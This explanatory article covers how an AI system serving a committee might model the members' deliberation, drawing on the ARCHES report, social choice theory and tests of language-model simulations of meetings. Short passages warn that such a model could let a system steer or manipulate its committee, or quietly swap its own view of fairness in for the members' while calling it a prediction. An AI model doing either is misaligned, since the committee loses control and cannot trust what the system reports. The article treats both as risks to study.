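# Modelling Committee Deliberation for AI Systems That Serve Groups

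## The proposal that an AI system should model its committee

Modelling committee deliberation means giving an AI system that takes instructions from a group a way to predict how the group's discussions will go and where they will end. Suppose that three power companies, a regulator and a consumers' association share an AI system that distributes electricity across a region. Their five representatives meet once a month, and at one meeting they instruct the system to protect hospitals in a shortage and to spread the remaining cuts fairly. When a shortage comes at two in the morning in January, the system has to decide whether a dialysis clinic counts as a hospital, and whether "fairly" means equal hours without power for every district or shorter cuts where most homes heat with electricity. Three of the five representatives would choose equal hours if they were asked individually that night.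 At a meeting, though, the regulator would present figures on deaths from cold, two of the three would change their minds, and the committee would vote four to one for shorter cuts in the districts that heat with electricity.

Gaps like these are normal. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), which deals with vague requests to AI assistants, observes that people often leave out whatever seems obvious to them. Among five people, different things may seem obvious to each without anyone noticing. An assistant can ask about such a gap, state an assumption and carry on, or miss the gap altogether; *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the behaviour of AI research agents in this way. Any assumption the assistant makes about a group has to rest on some picture of the group.

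Here, a committee is a group of people who must reach one decision together, whether or not they have equal authority. Economists often use a narrower definition. In *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009), the members are self-interested and pool their scattered, imperfect information by a rule fixed in advance. Deliberation is the exchange of information and reasons before a decision, during which members may change their views. Aggregation combines members' existing opinions by a rule such as majority vote. *Plurals* (2024), which presents a system for simulated discussions among language models (AI systems trained to produce text, such as those behind chatbots), makes the same distinction and notes that a group can do both. A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts. On the night of the shortage, the principal is the committee, and aggregation alone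 results in equal hours.

Researchers can measure how far opinions move. A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample before and after its members study and discuss an issue. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes how participants receive balanced briefing materials, spend a weekend in moderated small groups and put questions to competing experts. In a South Korean poll in August 2011, support for the country having nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 percent, and support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 percent. A majority vote on either question would have had a different result after the weekend. The figures do not separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing materials and the experts.

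### ARCHES and Direction 22

Andrew Critch and David Krueger made this proposal in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a June 2020 report on twenty-nine directions for technical research and how each might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

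Critch and Krueger treat the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, and they label each case by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, one person delegates to one system. In multi/single delegation, several people or institutions, such as the members of a committee, delegate to one system. An institution may still count as a single stakeholder if it is so well organised and united that the system can treat it as one human, so a committee that always agreed would need no new methods. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets this condition. They doubt that one stakeholder will control powerful systems for long, because outsiders will want a share of the control and the creators may disagree about how to use it. Critch later wrote that about half the motive for a follow-up survey of research areas was the worry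 that progress on single/single problems would not be enough for human survival.

Language models are still trained as if they will serve one user. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace this to the format of the training data, which puts every instruction under a single user role, and to training objectives that usually reduce people's preferences to one score.

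In Direction 22, "Modeling human committee deliberation", Critch and Krueger claim that a system built to serve a committee may need to model how the members deliberate as well as what each of them prefers. They compare the system to the CEO of a company. A good CEO knows what individual shareholders want and how much each has invested, and also thinks about how their views will change when they meet and talk. A CEO who had only telephoned the shareholders one by one might bring the wrong plan to the meeting. But a CEO usually speaks at that meeting and may set its agenda, so anticipating the shareholders' views can become a way of steering them. Critch and Krueger themselves warn that a model of a committee could make the committee easier to manipulate.

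In their view, electing a spokesperson does not solve the problem. Suppose the five representatives appoint one of their number to deal with the system, and this delegate tells it to run the power lines conservatively. If the delegate can decide alone, "conservatively" means whatever the delegate intends. But if the delegate is passing on a compromise between two companies that wanted wide safety margins and a third that did not, it means what those companies agreed to. To interpret the instruction, the system needs to know who chose the delegate, who can overrule the delegate, and whose views count for more.

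### The argument and its weak points

Some ways of instructing an AI system rely on the system having a model of what its principal intends. A committee's intentions depend on its deliberation, so a system instructed by a committee in one of these ways has to model the deliberation too. Critch and Krueger limit their claim to these cases. They grant that modelling the deliberation may turn out to be unnecessary, just as one can sometimes serve a single person without modelling how that person makes up their mind. For example, if the committee specifies the load at which the system must start cutting supply, the system can just start cutting at that load.

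It is hard to dispute in 2026 that some instruction works through a model of intentions. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document that explicitly asks for this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, and to respect standards that a user might never think to mention, such as staying in the programming language already in use. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and the users, and Claude is meant to trust them roughly in that order. This ranking of separate parties is simpler to represent than a group whose members change each other's minds.

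A committee could instead tell its system to act only on text that the members have voted for. Yang and colleagues tested something close to this. They write the system's task as choosing the action $a$ that maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, $\sum_i w_i U_i(a)$, among the actions that explicit rules on authority and access permit. They fixed the weights and rules beforehand, then tested 26 language models on conflicting instructions, requests for confidential data, and meeting scheduling. Gemini-3-Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 at picking out the instructions it should follow, a task that required no model of anyone's deliberation. The models did worse at scheduling, where they had to find out what people had not yet told them. The best model succeeded in 80.1 percent of cases.

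The users in these tests were synthetic, and a rule that the higher rank wins needs little interpretation. Such a rule can determine whose instruction prevails, but it doesn't help the system interpret the word "fairly" when all five members voted for it. Refusing to go beyond the text also makes sense only where doing nothing is harmless, and in a power shortage some district loses electricity whatever the system does.

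The system could instead ask the committee. AI systems can learn when to ask. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked before answering on 85.6 percent of underspecified instructions, and it judged correctly in about 84 percent of all cases whether an instruction called for a question. But the decision to ask can itself draw on a model of the principal. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user intends. To assess a question, it draws a guess from the list, simulates how a user with that intention would answer, updates the list, and estimates how well it could then act. It asks only if $V^{\text{ask}} > V^{\text{act}}$, meaning that asking is worth more than acting at once, even after subtracting the burden on the user. On household planning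 tasks, it satisfied users' preferences at rates of 56 to 59 percent, compared with 44 percent for an assistant fine-tuned to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked.

The same reasoning can be applied to a committee instead of a simulated user. Suppose the system gives a probability of 60 percent to equal hours and 40 percent to shorter cuts for cold homes, and that acting on the right reading is worth 10 and acting on the wrong one is worth nothing. Acting at once is then worth 6. Asking is worth 10 minus any loss from asking, so it is better only if that loss is less than 4. A single user can reply in seconds, but a committee has to convene, and the cuts begin in the meantime. The 60 percent would also presumably come from a forecast of what the members would conclude. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not test groups, so applying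 their reasoning to a committee goes beyond their evidence. It also partly supports the objectors, because a system that only has to know when to ask needs only a rough model of its committee, one good enough to tell contested details from uncontested ones.

The claim that a committee's intentions depend on its deliberation raises a difficulty, because the committee may have no intention about a detail its members never discussed, and then there is nothing for the model to get right. The five may even have chosen "fairly" because any more exact word would have split them, in which case a system that makes the word more exact reopens a disagreement they had settled.

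A committee's answer about a detail may depend on who attends, who speaks first and when the chair calls the vote, so several predictions could be equally good. A single person has no ready-made intention about most details either, and assistants fill those in every day, but a single person can settle the matter alone. The premise seems safe for details on which nearly any meeting of these people would reach the same decision. For the rest, scattered predictions are still useful, because they indicate that the system should ask or take the course that is easiest to reverse.

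A rival approach does not model the meeting. In an assistance game, a machine tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this to any number of people with widely different preferences. In the version the paper analyses, the people first do some work themselves, which reveals what they prefer, and the robot then acts to increase the sum of their payoffs. On the night of the shortage, such a system would add up how much each representative minded each kind of cut. It would have no reason to consider the regulator's figures, or the two votes those figures would have changed.

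### What the model would be for

Critch and Krueger give three uses for modelling the committee. The simplest is to save the committee time. Members leave many details unspecified, and the system fills them in by predicting what they would decide in a much longer meeting.

Modelling the committee could also help keep it together. Critch and Krueger hope that companies and governments that can share control of one system will feel less pressure to race each other to build their own, but this works only as long as the members stay. A power company whose districts keep having blackouts may consider leaving to run a competing system. If the shared system could predict the discussion in which that company threatens to leave, it could follow the committee's instructions in a way that keeps the arrangement worthwhile for everyone. It would need to use such forecasts carefully, because giving way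 to whichever member was most likely to leave would teach all of them to make threats.

The model would also help the system match the committee's caution. Critch and Krueger argue that each of two groups might accept some danger to the public for the sake of its own agenda, but that when both groups govern a system, public safety has two advocates. The system should therefore carry out instructions as cautiously as the whole committee would find reasonable if it examined the system more closely. Averaging the members' appetites for risk could give the wrong level of caution, because one well-argued objection in a meeting may stop a plan that the other members would have allowed. Critch and Krueger suggest that predicting how a committee accepts and rejects risks might be easier than predicting its deliberation in general. They do not test this, but it is plausible for a committee that faces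 the same kind of risk month after month.

### A recipe in three steps

To build the model, Critch and Krueger would assume that the members behave like some existing AI model of several interacting agents. They would then fit its parameters to the committee's observed behaviour and use the fitted model to predict what the members will do or think next. Formal theories of voting and opinion change could serve as the starting model, and Critch and Krueger add that any model chosen should be consistent with known facts about human cognition.

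The modeller has to choose whether to represent the members as agents with a shared goal or with somewhat different goals. If their aims are closely aligned, models of coordination may be enough. Otherwise, Critch and Krueger would treat the deliberation as a negotiation. The choice changes how the system interprets what people say. Suppose a power company's representative tells the others that its districts cannot take another hour without heating. The system would take this as information about the districts under a shared-goal model, but partly as a bid under a negotiation model. Neither model fits perfectly, because the five representatives all want to avoid a collapse of the grid, but each company also wants its own customers spared.

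Learning the model from a committee's observed behaviour is also difficult. Votes and minutes are an obvious source of data. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (2026) notes that AI tools already take minutes of group discussions, so full transcripts may become common. But collecting transcripts conflicts with another of Critch and Krueger's directions, which would let a committee discuss its AI system without the system observing. Even transcripts may provide too little data. If each of five members gives some weight to the opinion of each of the others, the model has twenty weights to estimate from a committee that meets twelve times a year and occasionally replaces a member.

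In 2020 Critch and Krueger found little work that implemented formal models of spoken negotiation among more than two agents, and they pointed to two-agent models for inspiration. Modellers now have far more to draw on. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisors, coaches and delegates in negotiations with several parties. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) evaluates simulated group discussions against a public collection of 500 recorded ones, with 1,974 participants and 14,003 utterances. Both papers deal more with text or structured games than with spoken discussion.

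### Tomorrow's decision, the longer meeting and the right answer

A model of a committee could aim at what the members would decide if they met tomorrow, what they would decide after a much longer meeting, or what they ought to decide. These aims are easy to confuse, and Direction 22 switches between forecasting a committee's future behaviour and imagining a meeting that will never take place.

Predicting what the committee will decide tomorrow is ordinary forecasting, and anyone can check the prediction a day later. To be accurate, the prediction has to account for the committee's flaws, such as a member who never reads the papers or a junior member who will not contradict the chair. This is the kind of prediction needed to foresee that a company may leave, since the company would leave over what happens in the actual meeting.

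Filling in unspecified details requires knowing what the committee would decide in a longer meeting. Matching the committee's caution more or less requires this too, because Critch and Krueger mean the judgement members would reach on closer examination. Stanford University similarly claims that the results of deliberative polls represent the conclusions the public would reach with more information and engagement. But the organisers of a deliberative poll hold the long discussion and record the outcome. The three-step recipe fits a model to the committee's actual meetings, which are short and hurried. This doesn't ensure that the model will correctly predict a meeting three times as long, in which a member looks up the figures on deaths from cold. To test such predictions, the committee would have to hold some of those long meetings.

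Records of how a committee behaves cannot show what it ought to decide. The 500 recorded discussions concern a logic puzzle with a correct solution, so the researchers can score a group's agreement against both that solution and the human group's actual choice. They also ran a classroom discussion with twenty participants on the ethics of using AI in hiring, which they treated as exploratory because there was no correct answer to score against. Deciding how to share out power cuts is much more like the hiring question. If a system substitutes its own view of fairness for the committee's and calls the result a prediction, the members may have no way to tell. A longer meeting also does not always bring a group closer to the right answer. Critch and Krueger list groupthink, in which members bend their beliefs towards the prevailing consensus, among the hazards of governing AI by committee.

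## How votes and discussion turn individual opinions into a group decision

Any model of a committee must explain how separate opinions become one decision. The simplest models only aggregate those opinions. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of aggregation rules and their limits, shows that a system could know exactly what every member wants and still be unable to work out what the committee wants.

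### Voting on fixed opinions

Suppose only the three power companies vote, and they have three options: cut power to every district for equal hours, give cold homes shorter cuts, or cut off factories first. They rank the options as follows.

| Company | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equal hours | Cold homes | Factories |
| B | Cold homes | Factories | Equal hours |
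| C | Factories | Equal hours | Cold homes |

Of the three members, A and C prefer equal hours to protecting cold homes, and A and B prefer protecting cold homes to cutting off factories. But B and C prefer cutting off factories to equal hours, so whatever the system does, a majority would rather it did something else. Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They also give power to whoever sets the agenda. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins.

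Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into one group ranking can satisfy five conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the conditions. First, the rule must accept every possible combination of individual rankings. Second, it must always produce a complete group ranking with no cycles. Third, if everyone prefers one option to another, so must the group. Fourth, the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. Fifth, there must be no dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences always become the group's. Majority voting on pairs of options satisfies every condition except the second, because it can produce cycles.

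Group decisions are still possible, because a committee can give up one of the conditions or use more information than rankings. The theorem doesn't apply to the assistance game of Fickinger and colleagues, which adds up payoffs, but someone then has to say how one member's payoff compares with another's. Cycles also disappear if the options lie along a line, such as cuts of one to six hours, and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of members, the middle member's favourite then beats every other option. Some theorists think discussion helps to produce such preferences, because people who still disagree may come to agree on what they disagree about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experimental evidence from deliberative polls is consistent with this idea, but more work is needed.

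A different problem arises when members vote on reasons. Suppose a committee may release a new AI system only if the system is both safe and useful.

| Member | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. An assistant that inferred the committee's will from the majority view on each reason would release the system, while one that inferred it from the votes on release would hold the system back. Both assistants already know everything A, B and C think, so better information about the members would not help. The committee has to choose whether to follow its majorities on the reasons or its majority on release.

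In *Deliberation verses outcome*, Carr looks for ways to avoid the contradiction, using the example of a three-member committee that awards a student prize. Loosening the criteria doesn't remove it. If meeting any one of three criteria is enough, majorities can find that a student meets none of them while two of the three members still vote to award the prize. Requiring unanimity removes the contradiction but gives every member a veto, which Carr expects to lead either to pressure on the holdouts or to no decision. A real committee might notice the contradiction and discuss it. B might then persuade A that the system is useless, or C might withdraw the objection about safety, and neither assistant can predict which will happen.

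### Preference training as a vote without a meeting

Developers of language models already combine opinions on a large scale. In a common training method, human raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1.

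When raters disagree, fitting a reward model's scores to their comparisons amounts to holding an election. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies the voting rule as the Borda count, which scores each answer by the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The match is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, whereas real reward models have to generalise from a small sample.

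Suppose that three of five raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each rival with a probability of 0.6, so its average is 0.6. Y beats X with a probability of 0.4 but always beats Z, so its average is 0.7. Y gets the highest score even though three of the five raters like X best. Without Z, X would have won. This breaks Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of X and Y should depend only on how individuals rank X and Y.

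Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. X wins both of its contests, so this step moves it into first place even though no rater's opinion has changed.

The raters also never meet. If the two who put X last noticed a factual error in it, the other three will not hear about the error, but their opinions will count in the scores as if they had considered it. This may not matter much for questions of style, but it matters more when a rater knows something that would change the others' minds.

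### Two ways to model a discussion

In 1973, the psychologist James Davis proposed a simple way to include discussion in models of group decisions. His social decision schemes are tables that give the probability of each group decision after a discussion for every possible split of opinion before it. To predict how often a group will be right, one multiplies the probability of each split by the probability that a group with that split ends up right, and adds the results.

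| Members right at the start | Probability | Group's answer if "truth wins" | Group's answer if "majority wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.064 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 0.288 | Right | Right |
| 1 | 0.432 | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 0.216 | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Chance that the group is right** | | **78.4%** | **35.2%** |

Under "truth wins", one member with the right answer is enough to convince the others, which is plausible for a puzzle whose solution anyone can check once they have seen it. Under "majority wins", the group does worse than a single member. The two schemes differ only when one member is right and two are wrong, so a modeller choosing a scheme for a committee should look at those cases. If the member who is right persuades the others half the time, the group is right 56.8 percent of the time. For a question with no agreed answer, such as how to share out power cuts, a scheme can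 still describe which faction tends to win, but "truth wins" has no clear meaning.

A decision scheme skips the conversation itself. Morris DeGroot's model of 1974 follows it round by round. Each member has an opinion between 0 and 1 and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including their own. Unless some members are cut off from the influence of others, they usually end in complete agreement. Real committees often don't, so Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the model by tying members to the opinions they started with:

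$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\, x_i(0)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is member $i$'s opinion after $t$ rounds, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$'s opinion. Each member's weights add up to 1. The number $\lambda_i$ measures how open member $i$ is to influence. A member with $\lambda_i = 0$ never changes opinion, and if $\lambda_i = 1$ for everyone, the model is DeGroot's.

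Suppose A, B and C start at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.95, and a member supports a proposal if their opinion is above 0.5. Each member gives every member, including themselves, a weight of 1/3, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 for A and B. The average opinion at the start is 0.60, so in the first round A moves to 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50, and B moves to 0.525. The final opinions depend on C's $\lambda$.

| | A | B | C | Vote |
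|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 2 to 1 against |
| After discussion, if C never moves ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 3 to 0 in favour |
| After discussion, if C is fully open ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 3 to 0 against |

The same starting opinions can lead to opposite decisions, depending on how stubborn C is and when the chair calls the vote. When C is fully open, C's early enthusiasm eventually has no effect, because A and B keep being pulled back toward their starting opinions and C does not. In that case, the proposal would pass after one round, when two members are above 0.5, but fail after two rounds, when only C is. To predict the decision reliably, a system therefore needs to know C's stubbornness and the time of the vote as well as all three opinions.

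### Fitting a model to a real committee

This three-member model has nine free parameters: three values of $\lambda$ and two weights for each member, since the third weight follows from the other two. A yes-or-no decision gives the modeller three votes to fit them to. The five-member power committee has 25 free parameters, with five values of $\lambda$ and twenty weights. Some parameters may also be impossible to estimate from the members' behaviour. If C never moves, we can't tell how much weight C would give to A or B.

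Transcripts would help, but members may withhold or distort what they know. Li and Suen review the theory of when members share information honestly. If all members want the same thing, they can share everything they know in a straw poll before the vote, whatever the voting rule. If they are known to want different things, no voting rule will get all of them to reveal everything. When members are unsure of each other's preferences, full honesty is sometimes possible under majority rule but not under unanimity. So if the power committee switched from majority voting to unanimity, its members might start to say different things, and a model fitted to the old transcripts could fail even though their preferences hadn't changed.

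Economists have nevertheless fitted such models to real committees. *Can Words Get in the Way?* (Iaryczower, Shi and Shum, 2016) fits one to 3,239 criminal cases decided by three-judge panels of the US courts of appeals. In the model, each judge has an imperfect private impression of whether the trial court made an error, and a personal standard for how much evidence it takes to overturn the verdict. The judges communicate and then vote. The data include their votes but not their discussions. Many combinations of bias, accuracy and discussion fit the votes equally well, so the paper estimates a range of possible parameters.

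That range is very wide. In one combination, each judge's private impression is right 90 percent of the time, but the panel overturns about 26 percent of verdicts regardless of what the judges have seen, because what they infer from the discussion outweighs their own information. The panel is wrong about half the time, yet its pattern of votes matches the data. Across the range, discussion could reduce errors when the judges tended to disagree beforehand or had poor information, but it tended to increase errors when they were like-minded and well informed. Judges with quite different biases could also vote unanimously, so a system shouldn't take a run of unanimous votes as proof that a committee's members want the same thing.

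Records of who spoke, and in what order, give a modeller more information. *Sequential Deliberation in Collective Decision-Making* (López-Moctezuma, 2018) uses such records from 1970 to 2008 for the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. In its model, members speak in turn, and each recommends a higher or lower rate after weighing their own information and leanings against earlier speakers' recommendations. The model explained 92 percent of recommendations, compared with 86 percent for a model based on members' leanings alone and 76 percent for one with private information but no learning from other speakers.

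López-Moctezuma also estimates that a typical member would change their recommendation in 36 percent of meetings after listening to the earlier speakers. The estimate compares the fitted model with a simulated meeting in which nobody listens, so it is only as reliable as the model. The comparison between 92 and 86 percent is probably more useful to someone building a committee model. Listening clearly improved the fit, but the members' fixed leanings could explain most recommendations.

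It is also unclear what the members learn from each other. In *Policy by Committee*, Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract the arguments from transcripts of 365 meetings of the same committee between 1976 and 2019. Members cited public sources in 82 percent of the arguments, and 78 percent of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same topics. Members seemed to differ less in what they knew than in how they thought the economy worked, such as how strongly they expected low unemployment to raise inflation. If so, the "private information" in the other models may partly represent members' own theories of the economy.

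Laarits and colleagues also found that the committee leaned towards members whose recent forecasts had been more accurate. A one-standard-deviation improvement in accuracy lowered a member's probability of dissenting by 3 to 6 percentage points, compared with an average dissent rate of 6.9 percent. The basic Friedkin–Johnsen model cannot represent this shift because its weights stay the same from meeting to meeting. On the power committee, a regulator who correctly predicted January's deaths from cold would presumably have more influence in February, and a system still using December's weights would underestimate that influence.

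### How opinions move in large deliberative polls

Deliberative polls involve far more people than a committee, and some have control groups. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed three of these polls, all held online in small groups with an automated moderator. Two were community forums run with Meta. The 2022 forum, on safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. The 2023 forum, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls. Assignment was random, and the controls answered the same two surveys without briefing materials, discussion or expert panels.

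Goyal and colleagues tested whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom or just moves everyone in the same direction. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the order of people's opinions before and after. If no pair of people changes order, $\tau$ is 1, and if half of all pairs do, it is 0. In 2022 the median across questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, and participants had the lower value on 69 of 71 questions. In 2023 the medians were 0.327 and 0.385, and participants were lower on 41 of 44 questions.

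The effect is very consistent but small. Converted into pairs, the 2022 medians mean that about 38 percent of pairs changed order among participants and 35 percent among controls, who had only answered a survey twice. This is a problem for any committee model that takes its starting opinions from a questionnaire, because the answers may be different a few weeks later even without discussion.

Deliberation did not reliably reduce disagreement, so a system that assumed it always does would have been wrong on some questions. In 2022, the spread of opinion grew on 39 percent of questions among participants, compared with 3 percent among controls. In 2023, the figures were 9 and 2 percent.

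Goyal and colleagues see these results as a challenge to averaging models, many of which cannot explain the reordering. The challenge is strongest for models in which everyone is equally open and gives the same weights, because opinions in those models never change order. In the worked case above with an open C, however, B starts below C and ends slightly above it, purely because the members differ in openness. The evidence therefore counts more against treating members as interchangeable than against the Friedkin–Johnsen model as a whole.

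The third event, *Shaping Our Future*, took place in 2021 with 617 participants from 38 US colleges and other post-secondary institutions. It had no control group, but researchers could match its transcripts to survey answers. A language model rated 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal under discussion (scored from 0 to 2), how well the speaker backed them up with examples or anecdotes, and whether they added anything new. Where average support in a group was one point higher, the group's opinion moved 1.60 points further towards the proposal on a scale of 0 to 10. Among people who had not spoken about that proposal, opinion moved 1.19 points further.

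The link between support and opinion change was stronger in groups whose statements were better justified. New points made no detectable difference, although Goyal and colleagues caution that their measure of novelty may be at fault. These results don't prove that the speeches changed anyone's mind, because people already persuaded by the briefing materials would also have spoken in favour. But if the link does reflect persuasion, a member's influence depends partly on how well they argue in that discussion, and a model with a single fixed weight for each pair of members can't capture this variation.

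## Testing whether language models can reproduce a group's deliberation

Another way to build a committee model is to give a language model the available information about each member, tell it to speak and decide as that person would, and let the simulated members hold the meeting. The power committee's system could have run such a meeting on the night of the shortage and acted on the result. Whether it should have trusted the result depends on how closely simulated meetings follow real ones.

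### What a simulated member has to match

A simulated regulator could copy the real regulator's words. It could also use different words but move the discussion the same way at each step, or take a different path and still bring the committee to an equally good result. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define all three standards and argue for the last. In their view, a stand-in is good if the decision process yields outcomes that the participants value as much, on average, as the outcomes they would have reached themselves. They measure the shortfall as

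$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*,\tau}[Q(\omega)],\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi,\tau}[Q(\omega)]\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the behaviour of the real group, $\tilde\pi$ is that of the group with stand-ins, $\tau$ is the decision procedure, $\omega$ is the outcome, $Q$ is the value of the outcome to each participant, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two results. Because of the maximum, a stand-in has to work under every procedure the modeller cares about.

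Judging a model by whether it copies the group's words is too strict, because "deaths from cold" and "winter mortality" may have the same effect on a meeting. It is also too lax, because small errors in each remark can add up over a long discussion.

To test the idea, Jarrett and colleagues used data from an experiment in which an AI mediator drafted consensus statements for groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, read the mediator's draft and wrote a critique, and the mediator then revised the draft. The data cover 1,662 of these episodes and 2,290 participants. Jarrett and colleagues trained two language models to write a person's critique from that person's opinion and the draft, then tested the models on 330 episodes with new people and new questions. Predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all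 when the trained models' critiques replaced one or all of the human ones, while untrained models did clearly worse.

In one episode, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive the wealthy abroad. The larger trained model reproduced this worry, while the smaller one's response only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance.

The result is encouraging but narrow. The models replaced only the critiques, so the mediator still had everyone's real opinion. The approval scores for the new statements came from another model, not from people. The mediator also tended to ignore critiques that differed from the rest, so a bad imitation of one person had little effect. And the participants never saw each other's texts, so they couldn't persuade one another. On the power committee, the regulator's remark affects the decision through four other people, who may react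 to its tone or to who made it.

Every member can also value two plans equally even though the plans are different decisions, such as cutting off different districts.

### Predicting the Federal Reserve

The committee that sets US interest rates is well suited to testing simulations of whole meetings because it publishes its decisions and votes. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, simulated the eight meetings of 2018 with agents named after real members and got six of the eight decisions right. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75 percent accuracy for 2023 and 2024.

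That is 15 meetings out of 16. The real committee left rates unchanged at nine of them, so always predicting "no change" would have scored 56.25 percent. Hou and colleagues also report 62.5 percent for an earlier statistical model and 31.25 percent for a simple linear regression, which did worse than always predicting no change. Two other versions of their system got 14 meetings right, so the best version beat them by only one meeting.

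A more informative comparison would be how often the outcome with the highest market odds was correct, but Hou and colleagues do not report this. The system receives the odds of a rate change implied by market prices, and an analyst agent interprets them before the simulated members begin their discussion. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the discussion added anything to what traders already expected.

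The language model's training text may also have contained some of the answers. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it may include material on past monetary policy. They argue that the system reasons from the data it receives, since it beats models that rely on pretrained knowledge alone, but they do not separately score meetings held after the model's training data end. Seok and colleagues found that their model could correctly answer a question about car sales around Cleveland in 2018, a detail from one of the Federal Reserve's regional reports. They then instructed the model to forget what it had learned about the meetings. Its later answers mostly conflicted with the report, but such an instruction changes only the model's answers, without removing anything from its parameters.

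FedSight AI uses three voting agents that represent types of member, such as "Regional Pragmatists", and does not try to predict individual members' votes. Hou and colleagues score each agent's vote against the committee's decision, so correctly anticipating a real member's dissent would count as an error. MiniFed compared simulated votes with those of named members. For the five members who voted more than once, the simulated votes matched the real ones between 37.5 and 87.5 percent of the time, and the simulated members sometimes split when their real counterparts all voted the same way.

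Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, set a harder test. They chose 60 meetings at which the decision differed from those just before and after, gave their seven agents no market odds, and asked for a forecast two weeks ahead. The agents predicted 31 decisions correctly, compared with 30 for a rule that always predicts no change. The agents were better than the rule at predicting direction, since they never forecast a rise when the committee cut rates or a cut when it raised them.

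Takano and colleagues also compared the agents' votes before and after their debate, which is closer to a test of deliberation. Debate improved the forecast score from 0.42 to 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to rises, cuts and no change. This is some evidence that debate helped the forecast, but not that it resembled debate between real members. López-Moctezuma's estimates suggest that members' fixed leanings alone could explain most of their recommendations, so matching this committee's decision is a weak test of deliberation.

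### Replaying a puzzle

Recorded discussions allow a closer comparison. The largest collection in these tests is DeliData, the 500 online group chats mentioned earlier about a logic puzzle called the Wason card task. Four cards show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The group must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, but many people choose A and 4.

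*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* replayed 100 of these chats. Each simulated member started with the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion. Otherwise, the simulated members would mostly have solved the puzzle at once, leaving little to discuss. They all ran on one DeepSeek model, which was tested in an ordinary chat mode and in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

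The main measure was full consensus, meaning that every member of a group ends with the same answer, right or wrong. The human groups' rate was 24 percent if silent members count with their last recorded choice and 57 percent if only members who posted a message count. About a fifth of the human participants never posted, whereas the agents almost always did, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person posted.

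| | Human groups | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consensus where every person spoke (45 groups) | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| Full consensus, agents see each other's messages (100 groups) | | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| Full consensus, agents see only their own messages (100 groups) | | 31.0% | 91.0% |
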